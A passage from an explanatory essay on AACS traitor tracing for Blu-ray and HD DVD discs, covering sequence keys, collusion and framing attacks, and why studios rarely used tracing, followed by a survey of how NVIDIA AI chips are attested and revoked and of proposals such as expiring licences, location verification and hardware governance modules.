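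A single code would separate the players less well. Any code that gives 4.3 billion players distinct combinations of 15 scenes, each in 16 versions, must give some pairs of players the same version of at least seven scenes. The two-level design also lets a player store only 255 film keys instead of 3,825 scene keys, because each film key unlocks a table on the disc that contains the scene keys.

### Three leaked films

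If all the leaks come from one player, AACS LA can identify it after four films. The first leaked film narrows 4.3 billion players to 16.8 million, the second to 65,536, the third to 256 and the fourth to one.

Pirates with several players can mix their versions. A smaller system shows what happens then. It has nine players and three versions of each film, and any two players have the same version of exactly one film:

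| Player | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| I | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose E is the only traitor and the first three films leak in versions 2, 2 and 3. Film 1 leaves D, E and F as suspects. Film 2 leaves only E, and film 3 confirms the result.

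Now suppose players E and I together leak E's version of films 1 and 3 and I's version of film 2. AACS LA finds version 2 of film 1 and version 3 of films 2 and 3. No player has all three, so there must be at least two traitors. C, E and F each match two of the leaks, although C and F are innocent. Of the 36 possible pairs of players, six could have produced the leaks: C and D, C and E, C and F, E and F, E and I, and F and G.

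The pair then leaks version 1 of film 4, which both have. Only the pairs C and E, E and F, and E and I can account for all four leaks. E is in every remaining pair, so AACS LA can revoke E before it identifies the accomplice.

### The smallest coalition

AACS uses the same idea on a larger scale. As Jin and Lotspiech described it in 2009, the authority looks for the smallest coalition that could have produced all the leaks. It accuses a player in that coalition only if the chance that a larger coalition framed that player is negligible.

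Accusing the player with the most matches is simpler but can fail in a system this large. If nine traitors take turns leaking 56 films, each will match about six films. With 4.3 billion players in use, about 400 innocent players would also match at least six by chance.

An innocent group of nine that accounts for all 56 leaks is much less likely. If versions are assigned at random, a given group of *T* players includes at least one with the leaked version of a film with probability 1 − (1 − 1/256)^T. For *N* players and *n* leaked films, the expected number of innocent groups that fit all the leaks is about

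C(N, T) × (1 − (1 − 1/256)^T)^n

where C(N, T) is the number of ways to choose *T* players from *N*. For nine traitors and 4.3 billion players, this gives about six groups after 55 films and 0.2 after 56. According to Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, the designers had also calculated that 56 films were enough to trace nine traitors. By the same formula, two traitors take nine films and five take 27, so the number of films grows roughly in proportion to the number of traitors.

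### Framing an innocent player

A coalition can also choose its leaks so that they implicate an innocent player. In the nine-player system, suppose D leaks its versions of films 1 and 4, B leaks its version of film 2 and G leaks its version of film 3. AACS LA finds versions 2, 2, 3 and 2 of films 1 to 4. E matches three of these, while none of the three traitors matches more than two. Every pair that could account for the leaks includes E, so searching for the smallest coalition would also implicate E. AACS LA therefore has to consider larger coalitions before it accuses anyone.

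In the full system, an innocent player has the same version as any one traitor for at most three of the 255 films. Nine traitors can therefore leak at most 27 films that match an innocent player's versions, but one of the nine must have supplied at least 29 of the 255 leaks and so has more matches. With ten traitors, the innocent player can have up to 30 matches while each traitor supplies only 25 or 26 films. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu concluded that AACS LA might disable innocent players if a coalition had more than nine members.

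The inner code is weaker. Pirates can mix scenes from several players within one film, and any two versions of the film can have one scene in common. Four traitors can therefore produce a mixture that shares as many scenes with an innocent player's version as with any of their own. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu found that AACS LA might then be unable to identify any of the four from that film.

*Analysis on AACS´ Traitor Tracing Against Mix-and-Match Attacks* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2008) examines how colluding pirates could defeat AACS's tracing. It shows that any 20 or more colluding players, out of the billion that AACS supports, can frame some innocent player, however many films AACS LA examines. With 26, the chance of framing a particular player is 39.13 percent. Six can be enough if the pirates only want to avoid being identified.

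These results are for a simplified system. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the pirates know the codes and that AACS LA accuses the player with the most matches. Jin and Lotspiech wrote in 2007 that AACS used a more efficient method, which they didn't describe. AACS LA requires manufacturers to keep the table rows of a player's sequence keys confidential, which makes it harder for pirates to frame a particular player. But Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's limit of nine doesn't depend on the tracing method, because the leaks can fit an innocent player better than any traitor.

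### Tracing a model instead of a player

Sometimes identifying the model is more useful than identifying the individual player. If a manufacturer's mistake makes it easy to extract keys from every unit of a model, there may be too many traitors to trace one by one. But they all belong to the same model, so they count as a single traitor in a search among models. Jin and Lotspiech's *Hybrid Traitor Tracing* describes a way to assign sequence keys that allows both kinds of search.

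They divide the rows of each column into clusters and give each model a slot made up of one cluster from each column. In any column, two slots have either the same cluster or no keys in common. To search for a model, AACS LA gives all the players in a cluster the same version of the film. With 64 clusters per column and 4,096 slots, two leaked films are enough to identify the slot. AACS LA can then give the players in that slot different versions to find the individual traitor. It can choose the type of search for each film, and the players don't need any information about that choice.

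Slots also limit the damage if a manufacturer leaks all its keys. With random assignment, a large manufacturer could soon learn every key in the table, whereas a manufacturer with one slot learns only one cluster per column. The designers also had a legal reason for tracing models, since it was still debated whether the licensing body was entitled to revoke a player because its owner had used it to make unauthorised copies.

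### Why sequence keys wear out

When AACS LA identifies a traitor, it has to revoke the traitor's sequence keys as well as its device keys. Otherwise, pirates with two players could use the device keys of one and the sequence keys of the other. The leaks would point to the second player, but revoking its device keys wouldn't stop the pirates.

The sequence key block revokes keys one column at a time, as in CPRM. A player gets its variant from the first column in which its key is still in use. If AACS LA has revoked the player's key in a column, the player gets a link key to another column instead.

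Pirates can exploit the link keys if they have both a revoked player and one that AACS LA hasn't found yet. The revoked player's key gives them the link key to the second column, where they use a key from the other player. If both columns contain the same variants, AACS LA can't tell which column a leak came from, and therefore which key the pirates used. The leaks may even fit a combination of keys that no player has.

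AACS LA can prevent this by giving each column its own variants, but then there are fewer in each. With 256 versions of the film, the numbers are:

| Columns in the block | Versions per column |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 42 |
| 18 | 14 |

Four columns are still enough to distinguish 64 clusters, or 64 keys within a slot. Tracing becomes harder with more columns and eventually fails.

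The number of columns depends on how many players AACS LA has revoked and how many keys they share with innocent players. Jin and Lotspiech considered 32 revoked players from a slot with 64 keys per column. If these players hold half the keys, the block needs about 18 columns to keep innocent players working. Expanding the slot to 256 keys per column reduces this to six. In both cases, an innocent player has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of losing all its keys.

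In 2009, Jin and Lotspiech put the limit of the sequence key scheme at about 40 traitors or revocations. They didn't show the calculation, but the formula used earlier for CPRM gives a maximum of 39 revocations with 64 keys per column, 18 columns and a one-in-a-million chance of disabling an innocent player.

If the revoked players were instead spread at random over a table with 4,096 rows, the same formula gives a limit of about 2,550 revocations. But only about 130 of these would fit within four columns, so tracing would suffer long before revocation failed.

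Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu calculated a limit of 85 revocations for the table of 255 films by 256 versions. In the worst case, each of the 85 revoked players shares a different set of three keys with the same innocent player, so together they hold all 255 of its keys.

### The unified media key block

The 21 May 2009 version of the AACS specification added support for the unified media key block, which replaces sequence key blocks (AACS LA, 2019). Jin and Lotspiech had developed the idea by early 2007, when they applied for a patent. A conference accepted their paper that year, but they withdrew it because of plans to commercialise the system.

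A unified media key block gives different media key variants to different groups of players in the cover, so each player needs only its device keys to find its version of the film. These variants replace the ones that early players compute with sequence keys.

In the eight-device tree, AACS LA could give variants 1 to 4 of a film to the groups {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,7}, respectively. If variant 2 leaks, the traitor is device 2 or 3. On the next film, AACS LA could give device 2 variant 1, device 3 variant 2 and every other device variant 3. If the traitor leaks that film too, the leaked variant identifies the device.

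AACS has 1,024 variants, so the groups shrink much faster. Among four million players, three leaks are enough to find a traitor working alone. The first narrows the search to about 4,000 players and the second to about four.

All 1,024 variants remain available however many players AACS LA revokes. A revoked player belongs to none of the groups and can't decrypt any variant, so pirates gain nothing by adding its keys to those of an undetected player. Jin and Lotspiech estimated that the new system could trace 10,000 traitors, using the same sample parameters that gave a limit of 40 for sequence keys.

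AACS LA can use the same block to trace a captured decoder. The version that the decoder decrypts indicates whose keys it contains.

### Six hundred tests instead of 100 million

Jin and Lotspiech simulated the new method on a laptop with four million players and 1,024 variants. They assumed that the traitors choose at random whose keys to use, ran the simulation 50 times for each coalition size, and counted the tests needed to find every traitor. They also derived a formula for the maximum number of tests for *t* traitors among *N* players with *q* variants:

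t × log N / (log q − log(t + 1))

| Traitors | Tests in the simulation | Tests by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 34 |
| 50 | 250 | 250 |
| 100 | 600 | 660 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 1,870 |

For 100 traitors, the older method of replacing entries with noise needs 100 million tests, which would take about 190 years at one minute per test. The new method takes ten hours at the same rate.

The formula also shows that the improvement ends as the number of traitors approaches 1,023. AACS LA has to divide the variants among the groups that contain traitors and one group for everyone else. With that many traitors, each group gets only one variant, so AACS LA can't split any group further.

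Ten hours is realistic for a captured decoder, which AACS LA can test as often as it likes. In an anonymous attack, AACS LA gets a new test only when pirates leak another film, so finding 100 traitors would take about 600 leaked films.

Since studios order blocks long before the discs go on sale, Jin and Lotspiech proposed preparing them in batches. AACS LA divides the tree into about 32,000 branches and assigns the 1,024 variants to them differently for each film. After a series of leaks, it looks for the smallest set of branches that accounts for the leaks, using the same method as for sequence keys. It then subdivides those branches and prepares a second batch. In a tree with 30 levels, two batches are enough to identify individual players if the traitors use all their keys in each round.

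These blocks are fairly large. If each group takes 21 bytes, as in an ordinary MKB, 32,000 groups take up about 700 kilobytes.

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu published a similar design in 2009. It also assigns versions to groups in the tree and needs no keys beyond the device keys already in AACS players. They showed that tracing can work with only two versions of each scene, although it then takes more leaked films.

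### Two kinds of block on one disc

Players built for sequence keys can't use the unified block, so AACS LA had to keep supporting both. It calls the older players Class I and the newer ones Class II. If a Blu-ray disc carries either kind of block, it must carry the same number of both, up to six of each. Both kinds can lead to the same 256 playlists, so the disc needs only one set of alternative scenes.

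The new block therefore removed the limit on revocations only for newer players. Pirates who extracted keys from older players would still decrypt films through the sequence key block, where tracing gets harder with each revocation.

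## Why tracing was little used

In January 2007 Felten asked his readers whether any HD DVD used sequence keys, because he had not seen one that did. Anyone can check a disc for sequence keys, since a disc that uses them contains a separate file for the sequence key block. In February, he had still neither seen nor heard of such a disc. AACS LA had also used the same processing keys on every disc, although varying them would have helped it trace leaks. Felten was puzzled that AACS LA had designed these features, required every player to support them, and then left them unused.

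Processing keys can be used for tracing as well as for distributing the media key, because the tracing procedure of Naor and colleagues works by dividing the groups that share these keys.

### What the discs show

Ordinary Blu-ray discs seem never to have used AACS's tracing features. mike admin, who works on MakeMKV, software that has to handle whatever the discs contain, lists the design with unified media key blocks as publicly documented but "never used on any discs". AACS LA requires a Blu-ray disc with either unified media key blocks or sequence key blocks to carry both, so discs made under that rule can't have had sequence key blocks either, though some earlier discs might have. Jin and Lotspiech wrote in 2009 that AACS had "deployed" sequence keys. Players did hold the keys, but that doesn't show that any disc used them.

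Variants did reach the shops on Ultra HD Blu-ray, which has its own system, AACS2. The films *Fury* and *The Patriot* came out on 22 May 2018 with version 2.1, which mike admin equates with the unused Blu-ray design. In *Attention. Ver 2.1 protection out* (2018), a thread on MakeMKV's forum, the same developer explained that the disc holds two versions of some segments of the film, and that each player can decrypt only one version of each. The version a player decrypts therefore reveals one bit of a number derived from the player's position in the tree.

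The developer counted 65,536 possible cuts of each film, which corresponds to 16 segments. If the AACS2 tree has 2^31 leaves, one leaked film would narrow the search to about 33,000 of them, and a second film that encoded the remaining bits could identify the leaf.

| Tracing feature | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Sequence keys | None on any disc Felten had seen by February 2007 |
| Varying the processing keys | None by February 2007 |
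| Unified media key block on Blu-ray | Never used, according to mike admin |
| Variants in BD+ | Used on late BD+ discs, according to mike admin |
| Variants in AACS 2.1 | Used on two films in May 2018 |
| Marks added by AACS2 players | Players contain the code, but it may not always be active |

The last method doesn't need variants on the disc. According to mike admin, AACS2 players can write their model and serial number into the picture as they decrypt it, and the mark survives if somebody records the screen. The developer wrote in their list of versions that players always do this, but was unsure in the forum thread. Another user pointed out that a copying program with its own decryption code could leave the mark out.

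Examining the discs doesn't reveal what AACS LA does with a leaked film. AACS LA could compare the film with its records and revoke a player without saying why. It also discloses less about AACS2 than about the original system. Its *License AACS* offers the AACS2 specification to companies that have signed a licence. In *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* (2017), Meerwald-Stadler wrote that little was known about tracing in practice and that it was unclear whether anyone had used AACS's ability to trace films. Sequence keys on Blu-ray were probably not used for tracing, because unmarked discs leave nothing to trace. Under AACS 2.1, AACS LA may have traced players without disclosing it.

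There were copies to trace. TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reports that in June 2018 the Russian company Arusoft updated its copying program, DeUHD, to support the new discs. Copies of *Fury* appeared online almost immediately. Arusoft said it had removed the "redundant data", but according to mike admin, every DeUHD copy showed the same one of the 65,536 cuts. AACS LA could still use that cut to help find the player whose keys Arusoft had used, unless Arusoft had mixed segments from several players. It couldn't use the cut to identify the customers who made the copies. AACS LA had told TorrentFreak that it would review the site's questions about the new version, but hadn't yet answered them.

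### Cost, disc space and untested players

Licence fees can't have been the obstacle. Under AACS LA's *AACS Content Provider Agreement* (2009), a studio paid $500 for an order of up to 100 media key blocks. The standard fee for the certificate that each film needed was 4 cents per disc, or $40,000 for a million discs. The price list doesn't include sequence key blocks, but even a separate $500 order for each film would have made little difference.

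Producing the variants costs more, because the studio has to watermark and encrypt each version and test the finished disc. Ray Cromwell, a reader of Felten's blog, thought this explained the slow start, since studios were still struggling with disc yields and video encoding and had probably not worked out who would do the tracing or what would happen after they found a culprit. Another reader wondered whether the software for preparing discs supported variants.

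This is a good explanation for 2007, when the format was less than a year old. It is less convincing for later years, since studios eventually put variants on BD+ discs. Disc space can't have been decisive either, because Jin and Lotspiech's design stayed within the studios' own limit and the 2018 method needs much less space. If its segments last two seconds, like the scenes Jin and Lotspiech suggested, the 16 extra versions add 32 seconds of video, compared with 450 seconds in the earlier design.

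Studios may have had a more lasting worry that players would mishandle the variants, though there seems to be no public evidence that this influenced any of them. If no disc used sequence keys, the feature had never been tried in people's homes, and the first studio to use it would have received the complaints if a popular model froze. The risk grew as manufacturers sold more untested players. AACS LA could have reduced it by testing players before they went on sale. Its current licence requires compliance testing, but it isn't clear whether the tests cover sequence keys.

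Some viewers also worried about picture quality. One of Felten's readers asked whether the variants would look like the marks in cinema prints, "an ugly smear on the screen". MakeMKV users raised similar concerns in 2018 but reported no visible damage.

The long lead time for ordering blocks explains little about why tracing was rarely used, because sequence keys assign the versions in advance and a studio could have used them without waiting for any results. The lead time does prevent AACS LA from adapting the next film's block to the latest leak.

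### Leaks that needed no tracing

Another of Felten's readers saw no need for tracing while the hackers were all attacking the same two programs. This was a good reason in early 2007, because the hackers named the programs they had attacked, as CDRinfo's *Blu-ray, HD DVD crack becomes a crevice* (2007) reported for WinDVD 8. AACS LA didn't need a trace to justify the revocation either, because the interim licence, quoted in Law Insider's *AACS Key Expiration Sample Clauses*, allowed it to revoke any key that somebody had extracted or made public.

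The same argument implies that tracing should have begun once the sources became harder to identify. One reader predicted that AACS LA would withdraw the software players when enough living-room players were on sale, and then start tracing in earnest. From May 2007, SlySoft kept its source secret. Sequence keys were meant to counter this kind of attack, yet there is no sign that studios started using them. Easily identified leaks therefore explain why tracing was little used in the first months, but not why this continued for the following decade.

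### What a trace was worth

Even a successful trace would have achieved little. Felten thought sequence keys wouldn't make AACS much more effective against smart attackers, because his model of the contest already assumed that AACS LA could identify any player that attackers used heavily. Attackers could still copy every disc already on sale and then switch to another player. Cromwell said a traced pirate would only have to buy another copy of WinDVD.

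For this reason, Cromwell thought tracing would become a serious threat only if it led to prosecutions. Shops and manufacturers can often link a serial number to a sale, and a manufacturer could require customers to activate software with a credit card. Another reader replied that pirates would use stolen players, so the trail would end with an innocent buyer. Shared keys make it even harder to identify a person, because the trace ends at a program with perhaps a million users, which is enough for a revocation but useless in court. Meerwald-Stadler also questioned whether an invisible watermark counts as proof, and whether a consumer whom the tracing algorithm places in a group of pirates is legally liable.

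AACS LA revoked a popular player, WinDVD. Some readers had believed that it would never do this, for fear of angering customers, and that it therefore had no use for tracing, but the revocation came within two months.

The low value of a trace is a better explanation than cost, because it still applied as the technology matured. AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM* judged that revocation had failed to make AACS effective again, which tempted studios to turn to other protection such as BD+. Tracing identifies which players to revoke, so it has little value if revocation doesn't work.

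### Who would pay

Sequence keys were optional, so each studio had to decide whether to pay for variants. But when AACS LA revokes a traced player, it can no longer play any studio's new discs. Suppose tracing one player costs $1 million and revoking it saves each of six studios $300,000. Together the studios would gain $800,000, but a studio that paid for the whole trace itself would lose $700,000.

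A studio acting alone also gets less evidence. Identifying even a lone traitor with sequence keys takes about four leaked films, and identifying a larger group takes dozens. If only one studio uses variants, pirates can reserve one player for its films and use a different one for other studios' films.

BD+ suited a single studio better. According to CDRinfo, once a player's manufacturer confirmed a hack, a studio could have code written for its own discs to detect the hack and respond to it. The studio that paid for the code got the benefit, at least until SlySoft broke BD+ as well.

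The history of AACS2 fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove it. When the studios acted together, they got much stronger protection for Ultra HD discs. AACS LA told the US Copyright Office in 2018 that the film industry had insisted on it, and that meeting the industry's demands had taken two years. But in August 2018 a member of MakeMKV's forum observed that only one studio had used the new variants. That studio was Sony, which also makes players and helped found AACS, so it had more to gain from protecting the format than a company that only makes films.

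Studios may also have wanted to avoid showing attackers what they could trace. The first AACS 2.1 discs did reveal a lot. Arusoft could tell from the main film file's new extension that something had changed, and within three months an outsider had publicly explained the scheme. Secrecy is a weak reason for not using tracing in the original AACS, because AACS LA had published the specification and attackers already knew how sequence keys worked. By leaving those keys unused, AACS LA mainly gave up the evidence they would have provided.

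### Tracing held in reserve

A defender of AACS could reply that tracing can be useful even when studios don't use it, because pirates who know that studios could start at any time might be more careful or give up. AACS LA has kept the option open. Its final specification for pre-recorded discs retains the chapter on sequence keys, and its 2022 licence still lists forensic tracing as part of the technology.

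But a pirate can check a disc for the sequence key file before publishing anything. If the file is missing, every player decrypts the same film, so AACS's variants can never be used to identify the pirate, and the threat of future tracing doesn't make leaking that disc riskier. Marks added by AACS2 players are a better deterrent because an owner who records a player's output can't easily tell whether it contains a mark.

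The MakeMKV thread contains some evidence of such caution. One user warned others not to share recordings, because investigators could trace the serial number through the manufacturer's update server to the owner's home. Others agreed that uploading was risky. But most of these people said they copied discs only for themselves, so the warning may not have prevented any piracy. The people who uploaded *Fury* did so even though some members of the public doubted it was safe.

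Comparing marked and unmarked films that the same studio released at about the same time would provide better evidence. If the marked films still leaked later or less often once copying programs supported both, deterrence would be a plausible reason. Messages in which pirates refused to release a film because of its marks would also help. The delay of about a month before *Fury* leaked isn't enough to show deterrence, because existing tools couldn't copy the disc until June.

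### Where watermarks lead to a person

The film industry does trace leaks in other settings. Studios send preview copies of films to awards voters and can give each copy its own watermark. In 2004 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, expelled the actor Carmine Caridi after watermarked copies sent to him turned up on the internet. A federal court later ordered him to pay Warner Brothers $300,000 over two films.

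A watermark doesn't always identify the person responsible. When a preview copy of *The Hateful Eight* leaked in December 2015, investigators reportedly traced it to a film executive, who denied having seen the disc. But they still had a name and an office where they could ask who had handled the disc.

*Forensics and Piracy Deterrence*, published by the Digital Watermarking Alliance, a trade group, describes using such marks to gather evidence for criminal cases and to enforce contracts with the people and companies that receive the material. It adds that watermarking does not restrict playback devices. The trade group calls the evidence "irrefutable", which goes too far, since a mark identifies a copy and not the person who leaked it.

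| | Preview copy | Cinema screening | Stream | AACS disc with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A named person | A cinema under contract | An account holder | An anonymous buyer |
| What determines the mark | The studio marks each copy | The cinema's equipment adds it | The service marks each session | The player's keys select the variants |
| Where a trace leads | The recipient | A cinema and a time | An account | A player, or every copy of a program |
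| Possible response | Sue, or stop sending copies | Tighten security at the cinema | End the stream | Revoke the player on later discs |

A disc factory stamps a million identical discs and nobody records who buys them, so any differences in the picture have to come from the players. Tracing with AACS therefore depends on every manufacturer implementing it correctly and on attackers using their own players' keys. A studio that sends out a few thousand preview copies depends on neither, because it can mark the picture in each copy before sending it and keep a list of who received which one.

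AACS has a similar advantage when the suspect is a disc plant, because the plant, like an awards voter, is identifiable and could lose its contract. AnandTech points out that only licensed plants can write a volume ID, so the ID on a counterfeit disc shows where the piracy took place.

Streaming services also know less about their customers than studios know about their awards voters, because a pirate can open an account with a false name and a stolen card. But they can act on a trace during the leak. If a service identifies the account leaking a football match by half-time, it can cut off the stream before the second half, whereas AACS LA would have to wait for the next pressing of discs.

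## How an AI chip could be disabled today, and what has been proposed

NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing, can revoke a single chip's certificate online, but this doesn't stop the chip from computing. Several proposals would require chips to receive regular permission to keep running. None is law, and NVIDIA opposes building a kill switch into its products.

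A compromised disc player was one whose keys pirates had used. An AI chip can be compromised in three senses. Someone may have extracted the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, or altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Or the chip may be intact but in the hands of somebody who isn't allowed to have it. American lawmakers worry most about smuggling. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

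### Identity keys and attestation

NVIDIA's chips can already identify themselves. This feature is part of confidential computing, which lets a customer run work on someone else's machine without the owner being able to read it. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but hasn't published a full specification. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

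During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip. Only a dedicated security processor on the chip can read it. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. (A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of software or a setting.) The check then works as follows:

1. The customer's software, called the verifier, collects a chain of five certificates. They lead from the attestation key through the chip's identity and its model to NVIDIA's root certificate.
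2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, checks each signature, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The chip signs a report with its attestation key. The report contains up-to-date measurements and a random number from the verifier, so nobody can replay an old report.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver.

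The server in step 2 returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, a response is valid for one day. A verifier that doesn't rely on expired responses would learn of a revocation within a day, while AACS LA had to wait for the next pressing of discs to distribute one.

NVIDIA can also give a reason when it revokes a certificate. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what an attestation result can contain, the verifier gets a warning if a certificate is on hold. In ordinary certificate systems, a hold is a suspension the issuer can lift, so NVIDIA could suspend a chip while it investigates.

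The reference values have certificates too. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate for one version of a driver or firmware, every chip running that version fails the check until its operator switches to another version. This resembles the revocation of WinDVD, except that the chip's operator loses only the ability to pass attestation.

Other companies can run the verifier, but they still depend on NVIDIA's data. For example, Intel offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs that does not send the report to NVIDIA but gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA's services.

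How useful all this is depends on what has happened to the chip:

| Problem | What attestation finds | What revoking the chip's certificate achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has extracted the chip's keys | Nothing, because forged reports have valid signatures | Verifiers reject the forgeries, along with the real chip |
| Somebody has altered the firmware | A mismatch, if the chip still measures its firmware honestly | Little, because the chip already fails the check |
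| The chip is intact but in forbidden hands | Nothing | Nothing, unless the holder needs to pass a check |

### What a revoked chip can still do

If a chip's certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The guide mentions no command that would make the chip itself stop.

The operator of a server can also turn confidential computing off, using a setting described in NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*. According to NVIDIA, applications run the same way with the mode on or off. A revoked disc player cannot decrypt films released after its revocation, but a company that trains a model on its own revoked chips can leave the mode off, never request an attestation report, and keep using them.

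It is less clear how a revoked chip behaves with confidential mode on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the certificates pass the check. Gu and colleagues write that on the H100, the verifier reports the result and the user can then choose to set the chip to "ready". Google Cloud tells its customers to do this with a command after every restart. If the H100 accepts that command whatever the result of the check, an owner can ignore a failed check and still use the chip, even in confidential mode.

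This suits the system's purpose, because NVIDIA designed attestation to protect a customer from the owner of the machine, and the customer wants a truthful answer. When a government wants to stop a smuggler, the smuggler owns the machine and no customer takes part in the computation to check that answer. Revocation does hurt an owner who rents out chips, since customers who insist on attestation will go elsewhere.

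In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a series of attacks on the confidential computing features of AMD and Intel processors, including some that undermined attestation. NVIDIA's system works with these processors, so their weaknesses affect it too. The processor makers have fixed some of the flaws with updates, but they have responded to reports of physical attacks mainly by saying that they don't claim their products resist them. NVIDIA's threat model likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it matters more when the attacker owns the chips and can accept ruining a few.

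### Licences that run out

Licensing proposals would reverse the default, so that a chip works only while it has a valid licence. The authority would disable a chip by not issuing its next licence.

Three publications from 2024 developed this idea. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that chips from several leading makers already had much of the necessary security hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, examined "offline licensing", which doesn't require the chip to have an internet connection. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* set out a minimal version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update.

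A scheme of this kind would work roughly like this:

1. The maker puts the authority's public key into the chip's firmware and gives the chip a protected counter.
2. The authority signs a licence that names one chip and states how much computing it may do.
3. The owner loads the licence, over a network or from a memory stick. The chip checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't used the same licence before.
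4. The chip counts down as it works. When the allowance is used up, it stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

The licence could instead expire on a certain date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't stop or set back. Counting the chip's work avoids this problem, but somebody could store a licensed chip for years and still use the rest of its allowance.

Issuing the licences would be easy. If a million chips each need a new licence every 30 days, the authority has to sign about 23 a minute. AACS LA couldn't put a separate entry for every player on every disc, but each chip owner needs only the licences for their own chips.

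Choosing the length of a licence is harder. If the authority learns at a random moment that a chip has been smuggled, a 30-day licence lets the chip run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. A one-day licence would reduce this to hours, but if the authority's systems failed for a day, every licensed chip would stop. Attackers would also target the authority's signing key, because whoever stole it could license any chip.

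Petrie's version relies on three hardware features, each of which blocks an obvious way around the licence. Firmware verification prevents the owner from installing firmware without the licence check. Rollback protection prevents the owner from returning to an older version without the check. Secure memory keeps a record of used licences, so the owner can't load the same one twice. Based on public documents, Petrie found that the H100 appeared to have all three, and thought that existing chips with these features could support licensing within a year.

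But someone who already has smuggled chips has no reason to install such an update, and rollback protection helps only once the new firmware is on the chip. For chips already sold, the method therefore depends on owners cooperating or needing a later update for some other reason. It is more promising for chips that leave the factory with the licence check installed. Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could still defeat it, but expected them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

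### Measuring location by response time

Attestation verifies a chip's identity but not its location. NVIDIA says its attestation service collects IP addresses, but a chip's operator can easily disguise these by routing traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) describes a method that is harder to fool because it relies on the speed of light.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 100*t* kilometres away. Even over a straight radio link at the speed of light, the limit is 150*t* kilometres.

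If a company says its chips are in Singapore and a server there gets replies from them within 5 milliseconds, the chips must be within 750 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and about 26 through fibre.

The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is inconclusive, because network congestion also causes delays. In practice, the method can identify a country or region but not a building. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. An error of a third of a millisecond in the round-trip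 time over fibre would cause that much uncertainty.

The result can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. A smuggler who extracts the key can use a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a check that needs no key from the maker. The check identifies a GPU by small timing differences in its memory and combines this with evidence of its location on the network. A customer without special privileges could use it, even on a consumer card.

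A location check doesn't disable a chip. If the owner disconnects the chip, the authority learns only that it has stopped responding. To act on this, the authority would need to send inspectors, or make the chip depend on a licence that is renewed only if the chip passes the check.

### Modules that enforce rules

Kulp and colleagues also described a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. The chips would still work, but their owner couldn't combine them into a much larger cluster for training big models, which is their most worrying use.

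Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip. It would monitor how the chip is used and enforce rules agreed between the parties, such as a limit on the computing used for a training run. The parties could update these rules later. A secure enclosure around the chip and the guarantee processor would protect them from tampering. The whole design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

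This could cover cases the other proposals can't, such as an authorised owner using authorised chips for a forbidden training run. It also requires the most new engineering. The guarantee processor has to determine what a computation is for, which is much harder than checking a signature, and the enclosure has to withstand tampering by an owner with plenty of time and tools.

| Proposal | What happens to a smuggled chip | What the smuggler must defeat |
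|---|---|---|
| Licence | It stops or slows down when its licence runs out | The licence check, the counter or the authority's signing key |
| Location check | It keeps working, but its absence is noticeable | Nothing, if going missing has no consequences |
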